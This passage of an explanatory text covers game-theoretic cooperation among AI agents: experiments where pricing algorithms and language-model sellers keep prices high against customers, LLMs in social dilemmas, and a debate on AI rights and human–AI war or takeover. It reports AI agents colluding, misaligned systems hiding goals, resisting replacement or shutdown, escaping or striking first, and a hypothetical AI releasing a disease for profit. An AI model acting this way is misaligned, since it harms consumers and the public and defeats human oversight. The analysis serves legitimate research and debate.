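The programs discussed so far follow fixed rules, but many AI agents change their behaviour with experience. Their designers choose how they learn, often without knowing what situations they will face. Ronen Brafman and Tennenholtz introduced learning equilibrium for this case in 2003. In *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, Clifton and Riché distinguish the base game, which the agents play, from the learning game, in which designers choose learning rules and receive their agents' long-run average payoffs. Two learning rules are in equilibrium if neither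 designer would gain by switching to a different rule.

Even if the agents reach an equilibrium of the base game, a player may still gain by replacing her agent. Suppose Ann's and Bob's agents play chicken repeatedly, adapt to each other, and settle into a pattern in which Ann's gives way and Bob's defects. Neither agent would gain by changing its action alone. But if Ann replaced hers with one that always defects, Bob's would learn to give way, and Ann's payoff would rise from 1 to 5.

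Clifton and Riché construct rules that leave no such opening. The designers first agree on what the agents should jointly maximise, such as the sum of their payoffs. Each agent learns to maximise this and checks whether the other is doing the same. If the other departs from the agreed rule during one block of rounds, the agent punishes it throughout the next block, then returns to cooperation if the other has gone back to the rule. As with tit for tat, alternately robbing and submitting to such an agent brings a lower average payoff in the long run than steady cooperation.

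The proof assumes that each agent can verify whether the other's behaviour fits the agreed learning rule. An agent that can't verify this has to infer it from the other's actions, and may mistake an honest learner's early errors for cheating. The proof also assumes that punishment would leave each side worse off than cooperation. If one agent is too strong for the other to hurt, its designer can still gain by switching to a rule that exploits the weaker agent.

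## Experiments with learning algorithms and language models

Two sellers of the same product face the farmers' dilemma whenever they set a price. Both do well if both charge high prices, but each can take the other's customers by charging slightly less, and if both do that, neither earns much. Customers are better off when the sellers fail to cooperate, because they pay lower prices.

### Programs that learn to punish price cuts

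Q-learning is a simple way for a program to learn by trial and error, without being told to cooperate or punish. The program estimates the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given the prices both sellers charged recently. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random, and it corrects the estimate using the profit it earned.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. Prices settled above the competitive level, the price sellers would charge in equilibrium if they met only once. To find out why, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price. The other cut its price too, and over several periods both returned to high prices. The algorithms had learnt a punishment milder than grim trigger, because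 it let cooperation resume.

Other learning programs often fail to keep prices high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven of them in every pairing. The products were identical, so the cheaper seller took every customer. After ten million periods, prices were close to cost in 25 of the 28 pairings, though one program kept them near the maximum when it played against itself. Pairs that learnt only from their own profits typically took about 600,000 periods to settle, which is more than a year at one price a minute.

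Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They inferred which stations had adopted the software from abrupt changes in how stations set their prices. Profit margins rose after adoption at stations with nearby rivals, but not at stations without any. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software.

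If the software had only helped stations judge demand, stations without rivals should have gained too. The pattern therefore suggests that competition weakened, but it does not show whether the programs punished price cuts, as Calvano's did, or kept prices high in some other way.

### Language models as sellers

Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can set prices without the long training that Q-learning needs. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for two rival firms over 300 periods, with a separate agent for each firm. Each agent saw both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written earlier. The agents' instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation or retaliation.

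Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version repeated that profit was the goal. The other added that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to clearly higher prices and to profits close to monopoly level. When asked, agents given the first version also answered that a lower price sells more, so the extra words in the second version changed behaviour without adding new information. A later model, GPT-5.2, also kept prices above the competitive level.

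The agents' notes sometimes mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Its next price rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. This is better evidence than the notes alone, because a model's stated reasons may not determine its choice. But the effect was small, and only 239 of some 88,000 sentences in the original notes mentioned price wars.

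The agents retaliated, but weakly. When a rival's price was a dollar lower in one period, an agent with the first instructions charged about 10 cents less in the next, and part of that cut persisted. A rival that permanently lowered its price by a dollar could therefore expect the agent to eventually lower its own by about 20 cents. With the second instructions, the eventual cut was about 3 cents. These estimates are based on ordinary price movements during the runs, so an agent might respond more strongly to an unusually large cut.

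Retaliation also depends on what an agent can see. In the market with identical products, Bichler and colleagues found that language models kept prices high when they saw both sellers' full price history and set a new price every period. Models that saw only a summary of past results and chose a mix of prices every 25 or 50 periods cut prices close to cost.

Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time, in a market where the products differed, to find out which difference mattered. Whether a model named one price or a mix made little difference. Hiding the rival's price and replacing the full record with a summary lowered prices the most, though the five runs of each version varied widely. Models with the full record and visible prices discussed their rival in at least 96 per cent of their notes, compared with 3 to 6 per cent for models that had neither. As in the farmers' case, it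 is hard for players to punish a defection they don't see.

The models that kept prices high could be slow to respond when undercut. One learning program that used the visible prices stayed one or two steps below a model's price and took 71 per cent of the joint profit over 300 periods. The model kept its price high for about 200 periods before lowering it, whereas a tit-for-tat player would have responded in the next period.

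A language model did better against a program that raised its price one step after any period with a sale and lowered it one step after any period without one. From the third period on, the model matched the program's price, so the two split the customers. The program counted its half as a sale and kept raising its price, and by period 21 both were charging the maximum. This was a single run, but it shows that a model can lead a simple rival into high prices without communicating with it.

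Agents can also cooperate by avoiding competition, as in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where language models that sold several products divided the markets between them. Models that can exchange messages may collude openly, as they did in an experiment by the company Andon Labs that Fish and colleagues mention. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a security test had cooperated in an attack on outsiders.

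Asking a model about its intentions is a poor safeguard. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a merchant to collude, the answer was no.

### Agents with built-in empathy

The sellers in these experiments cared only about their own profits. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Mikeda and colleagues (2026) gave simulated agents a fixed concern for each other. The agents followed active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts on what it predicts will happen and how much it prefers each outcome. They played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

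Albarracin and colleagues measured empathy as the share λ of an agent's total concern that goes to the other player. The empathy weight w used for the farmers is λ/(1 − λ), so λ = 0.5 means w = 1. The table shows how often both agents cooperated when they were equally empathic. In the last column, each agent compared every possible sequence of its next three moves before choosing.

| Empathy weight w | Looking one round ahead | Looking three rounds ahead |
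|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 1% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 26% | 26% |
| 0.43 | 78% | 60% |
| 0.67 | 97% | 79% |
| 1.00 | over 99% | 89% |

In the second column, where w was 0.43, both agents cooperated in most rounds. This seems at first to contradict the theory. When w is between 1/4 and 2/3, the farmers are playing chicken, in which one of them defects and the other puts up with it.

This happens because each agent in these runs predicts its partner's next move from the partner's own payoffs and ignores the partner's empathy. It therefore leans towards expecting defection, and cooperating with a defector is the better choice when the agent's empathy weight is above 1/4. At exactly 1/4, the agent should be indifferent and cooperate about half the time, so both agents would cooperate in about a quarter of rounds, which matches the observed result. Above that weight, each agent cooperates partly because it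 underestimates how likely the other is to cooperate.

Better predictions should therefore reduce cooperation. In one comparison, mutual cooperation fell only from 87.0 to 85.6 per cent when agents with a weight of 0.43 learnt their partners' habits from experience. The effect may have been small because the agents relied on the original prediction whenever they were unsure of what they had learnt.

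Agents that planned further ahead cooperated less. Albarracin and colleagues explain that planning adds up the temptation to defect over several rounds, and they conclude that more capable agents need more empathy to keep cooperating. But their agents could not foresee retaliation properly. A player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector, so the agents predict that the more they have cooperated, the more likely their partner is to defect. An agent that expects this has little reason to protect a good relationship. The result suggests that planning ahead can reduce cooperation when agents model their partners poorly, but it does not refute the argument that patience supports cooperation.

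When two agents differed in empathy, the less empathic one exploited the other and earned more, as the theory predicts, and its advantage grew with the difference. Equally empathic agents recovered quickly from random defections if their empathy weights were high, but ended up in lasting mutual defection if the weights were low. The simulations support building empathy into agents only if their partners have it too, or if something else protects them from partners that don't. The agents' empathy was fixed, so they could not come to care less about a partner that had cheated them, as people seem to do.

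### Language models in social dilemmas

Researchers have also had language models play the games that people play in laboratories. *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) found that earlier models forgave more and retaliated less than people do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4 in effect played grim trigger, never cooperating again after a single defection.

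Language models are unreliable substitutes for human subjects. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), five small models played repeated games based on experiments with people, with either a fixed partner or changing partners. None matched the human rate of cooperation in either case.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, seem to cooperate less. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found this in several social dilemmas. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) found that reasoning models became free riders in repeated public goods games.

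Reasoning may not be the only cause of defection. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. In single-round games, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected, even without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that this is because developers now train all new models on text written by reasoning models.

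GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in most of these games, but this was not necessarily a sign of kindness. Sometimes it identified one action as dominant and still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable".

CoopEval told every model to maximise its own points, and a player who follows that instruction in a single-round prisoner's dilemma will defect. More than half of people cooperate on their first try, but experimenters don't usually tell them what goal to pursue. The models' defection is therefore evidence that they can follow the argument for defecting, but only weak evidence about what they would do with a less selfish goal.

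### Four ways to make cooperation pay

CoopEval mainly tested whether selfish models would cooperate if the rules made cooperation worthwhile. The six models played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by naming a slightly lower price than the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, T, R, P and S were 3, 2, 1 and 0. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in all, under four kinds of rules.

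Under repetition, the same players met again with a δ of 0.8 and saw what had happened in the last three rounds. Under reputation, players changed partners every round but saw their new partner's recent history. Tewolde and colleagues tried two variants of reputation. One showed only the partner's own recent games, and the other also showed how the partner's earlier partners had played in their own recent games, and so on.

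Under mediation, players could let a third party choose for them according to a published plan. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If Bob delegates, Ann gets 2 by delegating and at most 1 by playing for herself. If Bob plays for himself and defects, Ann gets 1 by delegating and can do no better by playing for herself. The mediator works much like the program that cooperates only with a copy of itself.

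Under contracts, players could agree to payments that depended on their actions. If a lone defector has to pay the cooperator 1.5, he keeps only 1.5, less than the 2 he would have had by cooperating. The cooperator gets 1.5 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection. Cooperation is now dominant, just as it was when a policeman fined the farmers.

Each model proposed a mediator or a contract, the players voted for the proposals they approved of, and the winning proposal took effect. Players could still refuse to delegate to the mediator or to accept the contract.

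Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four kinds of rules. Suppose a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it. Then mediation and contracts can each produce the better outcome's payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Repetition and the fuller kind of reputation can too, if δ is high enough. With the simpler kind of reputation, they prove only that a Nash equilibrium exists. The proofs use versions of grim trigger, with the original equilibrium as the punishment. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all these rules.

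The scores below are averages over the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after simulated selection.

| Rules | Equal mix of the six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| **Repetition** | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| **Reputation, partner's own games** | 0.321 | – |
| **Reputation, fuller history** | 0.227 | – |
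| **Mediation** | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| **Contracts** | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts and mediation scored highest, though the margins of error for mediation and repetition overlap. Contracts and mediation both depend on someone to carry out the agreed terms, which the experimenters' software did automatically. Repetition is therefore the most relevant result for agents that nobody can hold to a bargain, such as two farmers without a policeman, and it still achieved more than half of the possible gains.

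Contracts raised the total payoff, but the better bargainers collected more of it. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes "overly nice" under these rules, scored 0.557. GPT-4o, the least successful model, scored 0.450.

### Why changing partners hurt

The models cooperated more when they played repeatedly with the same partner, but much of that gain disappeared when they changed partners every round, even though they had access to each partner's record. People also have difficulty cooperating when partners change, though the subjects in Duffy and Ochs's experiment had no records to consult.

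The models made poor use of the records. They punished defection but did not reward cooperation. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round, and they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history. A model that cooperated therefore gained little from its good record.

Many games also began with defection. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all the models except the two versions of Gemini defected in 50 to 100 per cent of first rounds. Between two fixed partners, an early defection damages only their own relationship. When partners change, the defection goes on the offender's record, the next partner defects in response, and that response goes on the next partner's record. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few defectors may be enough to spoil cooperation for everyone.

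The fuller history should in theory prevent this, because it lets a model distinguish a partner who cheated from one who was punishing a cheat, but the models did slightly worse with it. Under the reputation rules, the models mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions in their written reasoning for 58 per cent of decisions, far more than under any other rules. The longer record may have been hard to interpret. The models also cooperated less under the reputation rules when they saw more past rounds.

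Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, warns against using the scores to judge reputation in general. The models had no way to agree on what counts as good behaviour, and a shared norm might have helped them. The success of mediation and contracts may also depend on the vote that selected a single proposal. Each score reflects one set of rules, and different rules could change the ranking.

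### Selection for payoff

Users will tend to switch to models that earn more, so Tewolde and colleagues simulated that process. They started with the six models in equal shares and let each model's share grow or shrink over 1,000 steps according to its payoff against the current mix. Without special rules, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, and the average payoff fell from 0.072 to 0.021.

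Under repetition, mediation and contracts, selection instead brought cooperation close to its maximum. Models that could find and keep a cooperative arrangement did well with each other, while frequent defectors declined. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen fell from second-best to second-worst as the mix of models changed.

This is encouraging for designers who can set the rules but cannot choose the agents. But the simulation only changed the shares of six existing models. A developer could build a new model to exploit the cooperative population that remained, as some entrants to Axelrod's second tournament wrote programs to exploit leniency. Tewolde lists this as still untested, along with whether the same rules would help agents collude against third parties. The players in these games could not disable or rob each other, so the scores are not evidence of whether a much stronger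 agent would keep a bargain.

### Responding to a meaningless score

Models can also cooperate in a single round when given evidence that the other player will choose as they do. Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and had them play a prisoner's dilemma once. Without such a score, all but GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

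Six of the nine models always defected at a score of 0 and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80, in seven cases out of ten, and never at higher scores. GPT-4o again chose more or less at random. Kundu and colleagues drew only ten answers for each score, so the rates are rough estimates.

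In their written reasoning, the models mostly cited their own payoff and hardly ever the total. They cooperated because they treated their own choice as evidence of what the other player would do. GPT-5.4 mini treated the other player's choice as independent of its own, so it defected even at 100 per cent.

This reasoning works only if the score measures something relevant. Kundu and colleagues computed scores from several sets of test questions, on subjects ranging from moral dilemmas to science, and found that the choice of subject barely affected cooperation. Gemini and Claude responded to the score even when it was random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated to some extent when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. When models judged similarity themselves by reading the other's reasoning, they tended to overestimate it.

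If a model cooperates in response to any high similarity score, whoever supplies the score can make it cooperate with an opponent that always defects. Similarity would be a sound basis for cooperation only if the models checked where the score came from or had reason to trust whoever supplied it.

### Incentives, instructions or training

If models cooperated purely because of incentives, they should cooperate more when the future matters more. Tewolde and colleagues varied δ between 0.7 and 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma. With their payoffs, a player needs to be 43 per cent sure that the other will cooperate to choose grim trigger over permanent defection at 0.7, but only 11 per cent sure at 0.9. Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment showed that a change of this kind makes a large difference to how much people cooperate.

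The models hardly responded to δ when they kept the same partner, perhaps because they were already cooperating about as much as they could. But when partners changed, the models cooperated more at lower values of δ, even though a lower δ weakens the incentive to cooperate. Their choices evidently reflect the fact that repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, but do not seem to reflect how worthwhile it is.

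Language models respond more reliably to incentives when the rules state them explicitly. A contract specifies what a defector will pay, whereas a player in a repeated game has to work out what a defection will lead to. Under every set of rules, most of the reasons the models gave concerned their own payoff or the equilibrium of the game, and they almost never mentioned inequality or social norms.

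Instructions also have a clear effect, as shown by experiments that changed them but kept the payoffs the same. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, one sentence about undercutting lowered prices. Kundu and colleagues found that some models cooperated much less when the score described how different the players were instead of how similar. The two descriptions can carry the same information, so a player who responded only to incentives would treat them alike.

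The influence of training is harder to isolate, because nobody has trained otherwise identical models with and without texts about these games. CoopEval left out the games' names and gave the actions neutral labels, but a model could still recognise the prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs. The models did best in that game, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that this is partly because it appears so often in the models' training text. Fish and colleagues do not establish why their agents avoided price wars, but they suggest that models may learn to do so from published work on cartels. If so, further research and court cases could strengthen the habit.

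The best evidence that training matters is that models behave differently in the same situation. The nine models in the similarity experiment had the same payoffs and instructions, yet at a score of 100 per cent some always cooperated and others never did. The difference must come from how their developers built and trained them. A firm that replaces one model with another may therefore change how its agent treats partners and rivals, even if it keeps the same instructions and incentives.

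## The debate over trade and conflict between humans and advanced AI

An AI system more capable than those in these experiments might be able to disable or rob its partners. Developers do not know how to guarantee that an AI system ends up with the goals they intended, and researchers call a system with other goals misaligned. A misaligned system that could plan and act about as well as people would compete with them for computers, energy and money.

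In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein ask whether the law could make trade more attractive than fighting for both humans and advanced AI systems. They propose letting these systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can.

### Attack or ignore

Salib and Goldstein treat humans as one player and AI systems as the other. Each player can either attack, by trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. Humans could attack by switching the AI systems off or retraining them.

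| | Attack | Ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Ignore** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

These are the farmers' payoffs multiplied by 1,000, so attacking is the dominant strategy. The payoffs take this form because companies currently own the AI systems they make. If a system's goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, the company gains by replacing it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The system has reason to resist, because it cannot pursue its goals once replaced. Police and courts would support the company, so the system would face opposition from many more people than its owner.

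Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs would produce an assurance game or a game of chicken. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it describes many conflicts and is the hardest of these games to escape. They therefore assume, rather than derive, the near-certainty of conflict without new laws.

Like the destitute raider, a system that already expects to be deleted has nothing to lose, so threatening it with legal penalties would not deter it.

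### Why protection from harm is not enough

Humans could instead promise not to delete an AI system or change its goals, while still making it work for them. In the model, humans who exploit a peaceful AI then get 3,500 instead of 5,000, and the AI gets 1,500 instead of nothing. The AI obeys because it would get only 1,000 by fighting back, and humans exploit it because they would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone.

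This is the only equilibrium. If humans became kinder and left the AI alone, the AI would do better by attacking them.

The arrangement is also fragile. The AI will obey only if it receives more than 1,000, and humans will prefer exploiting it only if they keep more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If a lone attacker could win only 3,999, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no such promise could resolve it.

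The AI would also have little reason to believe the promise. Everything it gains comes at humans' expense, so humans would be tempted to withdraw its protection later. The temptation would be greater if they expected the AI to become stronger, since they might prefer to attack while they could still win.

### Many small trades

Trade, unlike protection, benefits both sides. Suppose an AI system offers to design a vaccine in return for computing time. Without a court, each side would rather take what the other provides and give nothing back. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a court that awards compensation lowers the payoff for cheating from 5 to 2, which is less than the 3 from honest trade, so both sides keep their word.

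Humans and an advanced AI could not use a contract to rule out war, because a war might leave no court to enforce it. They could enforce a contract for a single trade, such as one vaccine. But the AI would also need property rights, or its owner could take whatever it earned. It would need the right to sue for harm too, since an owner who is allowed to delete it could threaten it instead of offering to trade.

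Salib and Goldstein then combine the two games. In each round, the players can trade for a payoff of 3 each, or one can attack and end the game. A lone attacker gets 5,000. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each player has earned 5,001, so Salib and Goldstein conclude that trading is better.

### How much trust and patience trade requires

Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a player who expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Salib and Goldstein recognise that their final matrix is an assurance game. They argue that trade is nevertheless the rational choice because it is risk dominant, but it is risk dominant only if trading lasts long enough. Attacking yields 5,000 if the other side trades and 1,000 if it attacks, so at even odds trade is the better choice only if mutual trade is worth more than 6,000, which takes more than 2,000 rounds.

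| Rounds of trade | Value to each side | Confidence needed that the other will trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 4% |

An appendix covers a version with three rounds. A lone attacker gets 10, two attackers get 2 each, and three rounds of trade bring 12. The appendix describes trade as risk dominant here too, but if the other side is equally likely to attack or trade, attacking and trading both average 6.

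The appendix also sets an attacker's total at 10, whichever round it attacks in, so a player that attacks in the third round loses the 8 it has already earned from trade. If it could keep those earnings, it would finish with 18 by attacking and only 12 by trading. Both sides would then attack in the last round and, expecting this, would attack in the earlier rounds too. Salib and Goldstein do say that their main argument requires a game with no fixed end.

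In a game without a fixed end, a player that keeps its past earnings should compare the 5,000 from attacking with the value of future trade. With a discount factor of δ, trading for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only when δ is at least 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. This is true above the threshold. At δ = 0.9995, trade takes about 3,600 rounds to be worth 5,000, compared with 1,667 without discounting. But at δ = 0.999, even endless trade is worth only 3,000, so no number of rounds is enough.

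How demanding this threshold is depends on how often the two sides trade. If they make one trade worth 3 every day, the required δ of 0.9994 per trade equals about 0.80 per year, but if they trade only once a month, it equals 0.993 per year. Salib and Goldstein describe their numbers as schematic, and we cannot determine from the model whether real trade would be large enough compared with what an attacker could seize.

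Trade could also increase the temptation to attack. If each side saves its earnings and the other could seize them, 1,000 rounds of trade add 3,000 to the prize. The required δ then rises to about 0.9996.

### Law as a signal

Salib and Goldstein argue that the law can address the problem of trust by acting as a focal point, an outcome that people expect each other to choose because it stands out. Giving AI systems rights would show that humans understood the gains from trade and meant to pursue them. Salib and Goldstein favour doing this early, while the systems are still weak. Humans could make weak systems work for nothing, so paying them would be a credible sign of good faith.

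The same article undermines this signal. To reassure readers that early rights would not be a trap, Salib and Goldstein argue that people would unite to override them if AI systems did something frightening. An AI system could draw the same conclusion and worry that humans might attack it because of what another system had done.

Treating each side as a single player raises a similar difficulty. As Salib and Goldstein themselves point out, a company that shuts down a dangerous system keeps the benefits, while anyone who might come to its aid shares the risk of retaliation. A few people who would gain from a fight may therefore decide whether it happens, even though billions would be better off with peace.

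### Why bargaining might fail

Even if humans and AI systems gained nothing from trade, both would lose by fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model of war to the two sides. He thinks they are less likely than states to agree on each side's chances of winning or to trust each other to keep a deal.

The odds of winning a war would be hard to judge because humans and AI have never fought one. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test does not show how likely it is to win, and biological weapons do not affect software. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of everything, humans think they would win nine times in ten, and the AI thinks it would win six times in ten. War then seems worth 72 per cent of the total to humans and 48 per cent to the AI, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein also expects some people to regard AI systems as mere tools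 and never consider bargaining with them.

Trust would suffer because AI systems may improve quickly. In the earlier example, a declining state went to war if its chance of winning fell over five years, but not if the same fall took six. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to grow with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and perhaps faster still if AI systems improve each other. Humans would then have reason to attack early, and AI systems that foresaw this would have reason to strike first.

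A deal can itself shift power, since an AI becomes weaker if it accepts an off switch and stronger if humans let it improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because even limited improvement shifts some power. But Fearon's later work suggests that gradual concessions can preserve peace if each one only slightly changes the odds of winning a conflict. Humans could permit small improvements and inspect the results, though this would fail if a small change in training produced a large jump in ability.

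Salib and Goldstein claim that trade avoids the problem of shifting power because both sides gain from it, but trade may only reduce the problem. In the example of the declining state, peace became possible only when trade was worth at least about 12 per cent of everything in dispute.

Goldstein fears that if war began, the two sides would struggle to limit it. Human enemies have often stopped at rivers or borders, spared civilians and refrained from using gas, partly because each side could retaliate in kind. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory for humans to threaten in return. Their data centres may also be inside human cities, where an attack on them would kill people.

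He suggests better tests of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they grow, and perhaps a territory for AI systems, such as Antarctica. Humans could also publish a list that names, for each human city, the computing centre they would destroy if that city were destroyed.

Some of his suggestions conflict. He wants AI systems to reason more like humans, so that both sides judge the odds alike, but he also suggests building systems that think very differently from one another, so that they find it harder to unite. An AI state would give humans a border to defend, but its government could organise a war.

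### Freedom or control

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett reaches a conclusion similar to Salib and Goldstein's by considering AIs' incentive to deceive. He expects the first misaligned systems that can plan ahead to be too weak to take over the world. Such systems have reason to hide their goals or try to escape if their owners can modify or delete them at any time, but they could pursue their goals openly if they could own property and trade.

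Barnett would also keep some controls on AI systems. He thinks people would lose little by freeing systems that shared human goals, because those systems could give their earnings to people. Salib and Goldstein expect granting rights early to be a sacrifice for people, which is why they think it would be a credible signal. The two views are compatible because Barnett is considering systems that share human goals, while Salib and Goldstein are considering ones that don't.

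A reader objected that the same reasoning would support giving burglars money so they no longer had to sneak around. The reader argued that whatever the law allows, an AI that wants more has reason to look for secret ways to get it. Barnett answered that people also want different things and mostly live in peace, because institutions make cooperation worthwhile. On this view, an AI of roughly human ability that wanted only to make paperclips would do better to buy wire than to steal it and risk being deactivated.

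The reader was not persuaded, because an AI that could own property and also get away with a crime might make more paperclips than one that only traded legally. In his example, an AI could double its wealth by secretly releasing a disease that killed its incompetent business partners. It would have a 40 per cent chance of being caught and losing everything, so an AI that started with 100 units would have 120 on average after the crime. The opportunity to trade legally does not deter the AI, because it would gain from the crime on top of what it earns from trade.

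He also argued that a bargain in such a case might amount to extortion. Humans would rather pay the AI than suffer a pandemic, but once they had paid, it or another AI could demand more.

Property helps deter crime, as it did with the destitute raider, but crimes must also be detected. In this example, the crime stops being worthwhile only when the chance of being caught is above 50 per cent. Salib and Goldstein would require AI systems to record how they use computing power and to disclose information to regulators. They would also deny these systems broad privacy rights and the right to copy or improve themselves without oversight.

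### Ants

People who doubt that a powerful AI would trade with us often point out that we do not trade with ants. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, replied in *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023) that ants could do useful work for us, such as cleaning places we cannot reach. We make no deals with them because we cannot tell them what we want or what we would give in return. Humans and AI systems can already talk to each other, so this obstacle would not exist.

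Grace's argument shows that a large difference in ability does not by itself rule out gains from trade. Cleaner fish, which Salib and Goldstein mention, are another example. They swim into the mouths of predators to eat the debris on their teeth, and the predators let them leave. This exchange works without language, as long as the cleaning is worth more to the predator than a small meal.

But communication does not ensure that the stronger side will choose trade. Spanish officials could communicate with Peru's villagers, and used this ability to draft them into the mines. Goldstein argues that ants are also in a weak position because someone who steps on an anthill loses almost nothing. The bargaining model gives no reason to expect peace when the stronger side loses so little by fighting.

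### Horses

Horses understood instructions and did valuable work for people, but engines took over most of it. Comparative advantage did not save the horses' jobs because it does not guarantee that a worker's output will be worth as much as the worker's upkeep.

Suppose an AI could use an hour of computer chip time either to do a repair or to earn 50. A person needs ten hours for the same repair, so the AI gains by hiring the person at any wage below 5 an hour. If chips then become so plentiful that an extra hour of chip time earns only 5, the AI will pay at most 0.5 an hour. The person still has a comparative advantage in repairs, but can no longer live on the wage if food and shelter cost 2 for every hour worked.

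Salib and Goldstein expect the wage to move the other way. As an AI becomes more capable, each hour on a chip may earn it more, which would give it more reason to leave less valuable jobs to people. They give the example of an AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible, and which would pay people to maintain its computers rather than do so itself. The direction of the wage depends on whether the value of an extra hour on a chip rises because AI systems make better use of it or falls because there are many more chips.

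The stronger side may also want the resources that the weaker side needs to live. Suppose the land and energy that support one person for a year would be worth 10 to an AI, while that person's work is worth 6. The AI would gain 4 a year by seizing the resources and letting the person die. It would leave the person alone only if it would lose more than that by fighting, or if it cared about the person.

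Salib and Goldstein recognise the danger that an AI short of energy will want the energy that people use. If it is short of chips instead, it has less reason to harm people, who do not need advanced chips to live. They add that a powerful AI could help build fusion reactors and so end a shortage of energy. But chips also need electricity, and an AI with plenty of both might next run short of land or raw materials, which people need too.

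Unlike horses, humans begin with the property, the weapons and the courts, so they can make an attack harmful to the attacker. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off switch, which need not always work, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI systems attacked. Destroying chip factories would hurt an AI more than it hurt people, so the threat might be credible. But such a system could also be set off by mistake.

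### When rights could make things worse

None of this would restrain an AI that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing and had no use for human work. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference to such a system. They also expect rights to matter little for systems that humans can easily control, so their proposal is meant for systems between these two extremes.

A system in between might use its rights to become much stronger. It could trade peacefully, buy computing power, and attack once it was sure of winning. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting rights is still better on balance, because without them war would almost certainly break out at once.

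That conclusion depends on the starting assumption about how likely war is without AI rights. Suppose humans would have a 50 per cent chance of losing a war against an AI now, but a 90 per cent chance once it had grown rich through trade, and that rights would reduce the chance of war to 40 per cent. If war were otherwise certain, rights would lower the overall chance of human defeat from 50 to 36 per cent. If the chance of war without rights were only 50 per cent, rights would raise the chance of defeat from 25 to 36 per cent.

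Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, and base penalties on how much a violation helped a system gain power. A system that owned property could at least be fined, but the penalties would deter it only while humans could still enforce them.

### Cautious AI systems and paid ones

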